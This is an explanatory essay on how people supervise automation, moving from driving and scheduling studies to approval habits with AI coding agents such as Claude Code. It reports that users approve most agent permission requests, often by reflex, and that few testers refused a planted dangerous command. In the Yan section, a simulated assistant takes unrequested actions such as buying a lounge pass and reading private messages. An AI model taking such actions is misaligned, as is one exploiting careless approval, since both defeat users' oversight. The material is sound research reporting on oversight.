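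Operators don't necessarily choose the level of automation at which they work best. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), participants had to detect visual and auditory targets. Some could choose among four levels of automation, while others had to use a level set in advance. People with poorer control of their attention preferred more automation. Participants who could choose their level did worse than those who couldn't, perhaps because making the choice distracted them or because they chose badly.

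An operator who picks the best level of automation for each task separately could also end up with a combination that slows her down. In Ruff and Calhoun's aircraft simulation, participants assigned new tasks to the aircraft and then had to reroute them. They completed both steps faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. Ruff and Calhoun attribute some of the difficulty to mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do.

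Letting people choose what information they see may not help either. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which people picked the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 150 missions. In the first, 73 students had advice from a computer that was right 80% of the time. On some missions the researchers decided whether to show how the computer had scored each vehicle, and on others the participants decided.

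Across the two experiments, participants asked for the extra information on 41% of the missions where they had a choice. They asked for it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice didn't make them better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The extra information also didn't improve their accuracy when the researchers showed it to everyone, so even perfect choices about when to see it might have made little difference.

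Experienced operators say they want flexibility. Ruff and Calhoun report that 19 operators of unmanned aircraft gave favorable feedback on an interface that let them fly by hand, issue a spoken command for a series of automated tasks, or use modes in between. When the researchers later extended the design to several aircraft, participants asked for further improvements. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports that users of this kind of interface wanted even more flexibility, including the ability to combine modes within a single task. These opinions are about prototypes, and the people who gave them didn't have to manage the extra options on a real mission.

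In one of the intermediate modes, the operator plans a path by using the stick and throttle to bend a line on the map, and the aircraft then flies it. In a small experiment, people usually needed less than a minute to draw a path, and Ruff and Calhoun estimate that this would take about 90% less attention than flying it by hand. Pilots who enjoy flying would lose a lot by using this mode, but it would matter little to those who care mainly about where the aircraft goes.

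### Who should change the steering?

Melman and colleagues studied a much smaller decision, which was how sensitive a car's steering should be. Sensitive steering makes sharp bends easier because the driver doesn't have to turn the wheel as far, but on a fast, straight road it makes the car harder to control precisely.

Twenty-four drivers aged 22 to 30 drove a 14-kilometer route in a simulator, once with each of four systems. Two systems kept the sensitivity constant, one low and one high. A third switched between low and high automatically at preset places. The fourth let drivers switch by pressing a button on the wheel, and a dashboard arrow prompted them to do so at the same places.

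On curved roads, drivers kept to their lane better and reported less effort when the car switched automatically. The two switching systems didn't differ significantly in effort while overtaking, or in overall workload. When asked which of the two they preferred, 13 drivers chose to switch for themselves and 11 chose to leave it to the car. They also ranked all four systems:

| System | Drivers who ranked it first | Drivers who ranked it third or fourth |
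|---|---|---|
| Car switches automatically | 12 | 10 |
| Driver switches | 9 | 4 |

A split of 13 to 11 is not evidence that most drivers want to be in charge, but the rankings do suggest that some strongly disliked automatic switching. Ten of the 24 drivers ranked it third or fourth, so they must have preferred at least one of the constant systems, which never adjusted the steering, to one that adjusted it automatically.

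The drivers who objected to automatic switching may have disliked its timing rather than losing the decision. In the overtaking section, the car changed the steering while drivers were still moving between lanes. In the curved section, it changed the steering 100 meters before the first bend, and automatic switching helped most there. Some of them might have accepted automatic switching if it had been better timed.

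Drivers who could switch settings themselves mostly used the option well. About ten selected the sensitive setting for the curves before the arrow appeared. But about five were slow to switch back after overtaking, and one drove all the curves on the wrong setting. Nearly everyone ended up with much the same settings as the car would have chosen. Many of those who preferred the button therefore seem to have wanted to make the decision themselves rather than to get a different result.

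Drivers did the steering in all four systems, so this experiment didn't test how people would feel about giving that up. The participants were also mostly male students who drove relatively little. Someone who drives the same car every day might get used to automatic switching, or grow tired of pressing a button.

### Letting a robot make the schedule

A robot that assigns people their jobs takes over a far larger decision than a car that adjusts its steering. In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) tested how people would react to such a robot. Participants worked with a robot in a team whose tasks had to be assigned and scheduled.

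Gombolay and colleagues expected shared authority over the schedule to work best, because the team would be efficient and the workers would be satisfied. Instead, the robot outperformed the workers whether it took over part of the scheduling or all of it, and the workers preferred to give it the authority. The researchers conclude that people would rather belong to an efficient team than have a say in a schedule that slows it down.

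This contradicts the claim that people always want control, but it is compatible with a control premium. Suppose a worker values having a say in the schedule as much as two minutes of her time. She will want to keep her say if it delays the team by one minute but will give it up if it delays the team by ten, even though she likes having it just as much. Most people in the betting experiments also gave up control when the other option was clearly better.

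The result also seems to conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people are more willing to use an algorithm they can adjust, but partial control was a worse tradeoff for these workers. Keeping control of part of the schedule made the team less efficient, whereas Dietvorst's participants could adjust a forecast by a few points quickly and with little harm to its accuracy.

The kind of decision probably also matters. The workers gave up the scheduling but still did their own share of the physical work. Many people find scheduling a chore and may be glad to hand it over. A person who takes pride in skilled assembly might react very differently if a robot took over the assembly and left her with the scheduling.

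We should be careful about applying this to real factories. A schedule in an experiment affects people for about an hour, but at work it can determine who gets the dull jobs every day and who gets to practice valuable skills. A worker might reasonably want a say in that even if the robot's schedule is faster.

### Shared and traded control

The systems described so far give a decision to either the person or the machine, but both can also act at once. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 distinction between *traded control*, in which the person and the machine work on the same task at different times, and *shared control*, in which they work on it at the same time.

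Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, is traded control because it manages the speed until the driver takes over. Some lane-keeping systems share control by gently turning the wheel while the driver holds it. Engineers call this *haptic* shared control because the driver feels the machine's input as a force. A warning light isn't shared control, since the driver still decides and acts alone. A car can also combine traded and shared control, with the driver sharing the steering while cruise control handles the speed.

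Traded control can be adaptable, like cruise control, which the driver turns on when she chooses, or adaptive, like an emergency braking system, which activates by itself and can override her. Someone who is happy with one may object to the other.

The paper grew out of ten years of classroom debates among its authors. It starts from six problems with automation: losing awareness of the situation or the mode, losing skills, having too much or too little to do, changing behavior in response to the automation, misuse, and disuse. One author argues that haptic shared control could remedy these problems, while another argues that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer.

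Abbink has argued in earlier work that the purpose of shared control is to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the automation's errors, not to improve performance. When the automation fails, a driver who is already steering can respond without first having to work out what is happening and take hold of the wheel. De Winter and Dimitra Dodou objected in 2011 that shared control performs only slightly better than driving by hand.

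Both claims can be true, because one is about failures and the other about performance in general. Suppose that with traded control, cars have two crashes per million trips when the automation works, and with shared control they have five. When the automation fails, 10% of failures lead to a crash with traded control and 2% with shared control. The better system then depends on how often the automation fails:

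| Failures per million trips | Crashes with traded control | Crashes with shared control |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the disagreement could end in the compromise that de Winter and colleagues reach. They conclude that traded control works better in simple driving environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. Automation should fail less often in simple environments, so there is less need to keep the driver involved.

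Some of the evidence behind the debate is weak. De Winter and colleagues note that experiments on whether automation erodes people's skills are scarce, because researchers would have to keep one group from using automation for a long time. In a 1958 experiment, people who hadn't practiced a tracking task for one or two years were worse at it during their first 15 minutes back. But they had stopped doing the task altogether, whereas a driver who shares control keeps steering.

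Handing over control also doesn't always make drivers less aware of the road. De Winter and colleagues cite experiments and an interview study of Tesla Autopilot users, and suggest that motivated drivers may use the attention they save on steering to watch the traffic. But people who choose such a system may well be more enthusiastic about it than other drivers, and interviews record what drivers say about their attention rather than where they look.

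### Intervening without a struggle

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of control in a driving simulator. They were interested in partly automated cars because drivers do less of the driving but remain legally responsible for it. *Meaningful human control* is the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that at least one person should be responsible for what it does.

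The 24 participants, all students or researchers at Delft University of Technology, overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. The car held a constant speed, so they controlled only the steering. After one manual trial, each person did four with shared control and four with traded control. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered toward a collision without warning, and the driver had to prevent it.

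With shared control, the driver and the automation could both apply force to the wheel throughout. With traded control, the automation gave up control as soon as the driver used more than a slight force, equivalent to hanging about 100 grams from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. If the driver then relaxed for more than a second, the automation gradually took over again. The driver therefore decided when to intervene, but had to keep steering to stop the automation from regaining control.

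After each trial, participants rated statements such as whether they had enough control and whether the car had understood their intentions. They felt less understood when they and the automation had pushed the wheel in conflicting directions. They commented that they felt less in control when the car resisted them, seemed unsafe or steered somewhere else. They liked gentle guidance in the direction they already intended to go.

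These drivers seem to have cared most about the right to intervene. They didn't object to every force on the wheel, but that right is worth less if a driver has to push against the machine to use it. George and colleagues recommend that designers make intervention effortless and make clear whether the driver or the machine has authority at any moment.

The failures probably made this right seem more important than it would on an ordinary drive. The researchers had warned participants that the automation was still in development, and it then nearly caused a crash in every automated trial. A driver whose automation rarely fails might rarely feel it resist her, and might resent having to keep her hands on the wheel. We also can't choose between shared and traded control in general from this experiment, because George and colleagues deliberately used simple versions of both, without features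 such as an audible request to take over.

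## What do people do when they supervise AI agents?

The drivers in the simulator only had to watch where the car was steering. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, can take dozens or hundreds of different actions in a day, and its user has to decide which to allow.

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix an error in a program that calculates invoices. The agent reads the files, proposes a plan and changes some code. It then stops and displays a command that would delete a folder, and she can allow or refuse the command. This is supervisory control, as in the resin plant. She plans the work, instructs the agent, monitors its progress, intervenes when it goes wrong and learns how to word the next request.

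When she approves each command, the agent works at about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. She can usually also turn on automatic approval, which moves the agent to between levels 7 and 9. The machine then acts first, though she can still interrupt it. An important difference from the resin operator's job is that a temperature controller only opens and closes valves, whereas the agent chooses its own commands, some of which she may never have seen before.

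### What people say they want

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks from nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 answers:

| How much the AI should do | Share of answers |
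|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

People were most willing to hand over travel and communication tasks and least willing to hand over emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none." They wanted more automation when they trusted the AI more. They wanted slightly less when they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling, so some may have wanted to keep doing an activity they valued rather than to control its result.

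Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favor "bounded autonomy," in which the AI does much of the work while a person stays involved, oversees it or makes the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment." However, only 8.8% of the written answers that the researchers could classify explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person. In 66.2% of them, people asked the AI to help or work alongside them, and in 48.0% they asked it to do the task for them. About a quarter of the answers included both requests.

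The 8.8% probably understates how many people want the final say, because the question was how the AI should do the task, and some people may have taken their right to approve the result for granted. Even so, the survey is weak evidence that most people insist on that right. The tasks were also hypothetical, and most participants already knew a lot about AI.

In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025), 20 people tried two assistants in a spreadsheet program and a design program. The automatic assistant attempted the whole task. The guided one automated only simple steps, which the user had to start, and gave illustrated instructions for the rest. Most participants preferred the guided assistant, and 18 of the 20 felt more in control with it in the spreadsheet tasks.

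But the guided assistant also worked much better. People completed an average of 88.5% of the spreadsheet task with it, compared with 35% with the automatic one, and nobody fully completed a task in either program with the automatic assistant. The researchers had built the automatic assistant to fail on some complex requests, as commercial products did at the time. People may have preferred the guided assistant because it worked better, so their preference isn't evidence that they wanted control. Surprisingly, six people still preferred the automatic assistant, mainly because they thought it saved time.

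### Approving and interrupting

Some of the most detailed records of how people supervise AI agents come from Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

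Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Similarly, 57% of the 203 coding agent users surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

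The interruption rate is only rough evidence of careful monitoring. According to Anthropic, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares hold for experienced users, those users correct the agent or give it missing information in about 3% of turns. The averages cover all experienced users, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who turned off approvals.

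Experienced users may also differ from new users in ways that experience didn't cause. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more comfortable with automation from the start, and those who disliked it may have stopped using the agent. Experience could still have changed people's behavior, but probably by less than the raw difference between the groups.

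Personal differences seem to matter. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, compared with only 2.1% for differences between kinds of work, and most of the variation remained unexplained. The differences between developers resemble the stable leanings toward manual or automatic control that Lee found in the simulated juice plant.

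### Commands and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans would by default use an automated check to review actions, instead of asking users to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends this change partly with evidence that people are poor at reviewing actions. The company had an interest in that result and chose which figures to publish.

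Users approved 97% of agents' requests for permission to take a particular action. This alone doesn't show that they were careless, because if 99 out of 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads every command carefully will approve 99% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests probably concerned safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users were approving them by reflex.

The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they didn't simply approve everything. But this doesn't show that they read plans more carefully than commands. Plans are easier to judge, because a developer can check a plan against what she asked for, whereas to judge a command she has to work out what it will do to her files. Plans may also need changes more often.

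Developers' reasons for intervening suggest that they care most about the direction of the work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 51% because it had changed more than they requested, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, but these developers still seem to use their control mainly to shape the plan, as a resin operator does when she sets the temperature curve and leaves the valves to the controller.

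Many users have also deliberately given up some approvals. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Others want to keep deciding case by case. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 22.4% said they refused to give blanket permission.

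### A dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a bad request. The testers did coding work with an agent in a test environment and approved or refused its requests. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Those earlier requests were routine, so the drop resembles the complacency that people in the flight simulator developed when their automation's reliability was constant.

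The testers' own projects were not at risk, so they would have lost nothing if a command had erased everything in the test environment. They also knew they were in a study, though not what it was measuring. Developers working on their own code have more reason to read a request, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often they would stop a dangerous command.

The stakes were the same throughout, so low stakes can't easily explain the decline. Differences between testers could explain part of it. Testers who approve requests without reading them get through 50 sooner than those who study each one, so careless testers may have been more common among those who saw the dangerous command late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random or how many testers were in the late group.

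### Wanting the final say but using it poorly

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which both behaviors appeared together. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of errands and travel. Seven actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the assigned tasks required.

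One group of 34 people decided whether to allow each of the assistant's actions. Another group of 35 first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, or 81%. But when the assistant asked about actions outside its assigned tasks, they approved 133 of 199, or 67%. The first group approved 40% of such actions.

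The 67% leaves out actions that a "never" rule had already blocked, so it partly reflects which actions remained. If all seven actions are counted for every participant, 60% of actions went ahead in the group with rules, still well above 40%. But the comparison isn't fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people for the group with rules. Participants reported high control whichever system they used, so their sense of control didn't depend on how many unrequested actions they stopped.

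Some of these approvals may have been sensible. All 31 people who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome even if they hadn't requested it. It is harder to see why 17 of 23 people let it read private messages, though the messages weren't their own.

People can want the final say and still use it poorly because they decide whether to keep it and how to use it at different times. A person who sets a rule is thinking about what could go wrong, and choosing "ask" has no downside for her at that moment. Later, each request interrupts her when she wants to get on with her work. In the bargaining experiment, players who kept the final say often used it to change good proposals, but people supervising an agent can fall into a habit of clicking "approve."

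In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, but 33.6% had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee said that having to click every few seconds "defeats the point of being faster."

As with checks in the resin plant, reading every request may not be worthwhile. If it takes ten seconds to read a command properly, and one command in 10,000 would destroy ten hours of work, reading a command saves at most 3.6 seconds on average, so a developer would lose time by reading them all.

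A better policy is to read only the requests that could do serious damage. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But this works only if people recognize dangerous requests, and most of Anthropic's testers approved one that was meant to be obviously dangerous.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code may still approve the agents' actions without close review. About half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing the code later may not reveal the damage from a bad command, because a command can expose a password or delete data without leaving a trace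 in the code.

Among developers who were aware of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both their awareness of problems and their approval habits. This suggests that ignorance of the risks isn't the main reason for careless approvals, though it doesn't mean that warnings make people careless.

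Even people who do check can miss the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that made a test fail, or had a defect with no outward sign. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and others misinterpreted evidence of it. Like the students in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, they had tried to check, so requiring more checks might not have helped.

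### Habit or justified trust?

People may approve more of an AI agent's work over time because they have stopped paying attention or because the agent has earned their trust. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of each in 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten such changes. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's first and last reviews.

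Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is a more likely explanation than trust, because reviewers who had only gained trust would approve more code but inspect it just as thoroughly. This argument is weak, because a rational reviewer checks less when failures are rarer, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on.

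Yu and colleagues' stronger evidence is that approval depended more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date. If the agents had simply improved, approval should have risen with the date. But reviewers may also have learned which tasks suited the agents, and so received better code as they gained experience. They acknowledge that they didn't directly measure the code's quality and can't rule out that the agents improved.

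Anthropic's usage data have the same limitation. A developer might turn off approvals because she trusts the agent, is tired of clicking, or is working on a copy of the project where mistakes do no harm, and the records look the same in each case. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of the practitioners they surveyed were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so someone who turns off approvals may not trust the agent with anything important.

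An experiment like those on the control premium could help to separate these motives. Developers would estimate how likely an agent was to make a harmful mistake, then choose whether to approve its actions themselves or let it run, knowing how much time each approval would take. Usage records show which option developers chose, but not how likely they thought a harmful mistake was.

Default settings make it hard to infer people's preferences from their choices. When Anthropic collected the data on new and experienced users, Claude Code asked for approval unless users changed the setting. Some of the new users who approved every action may have had no preference for doing so and just left the setting alone. Now that many sessions start with an automated check, people will approve fewer actions themselves even if their preferences haven't changed.
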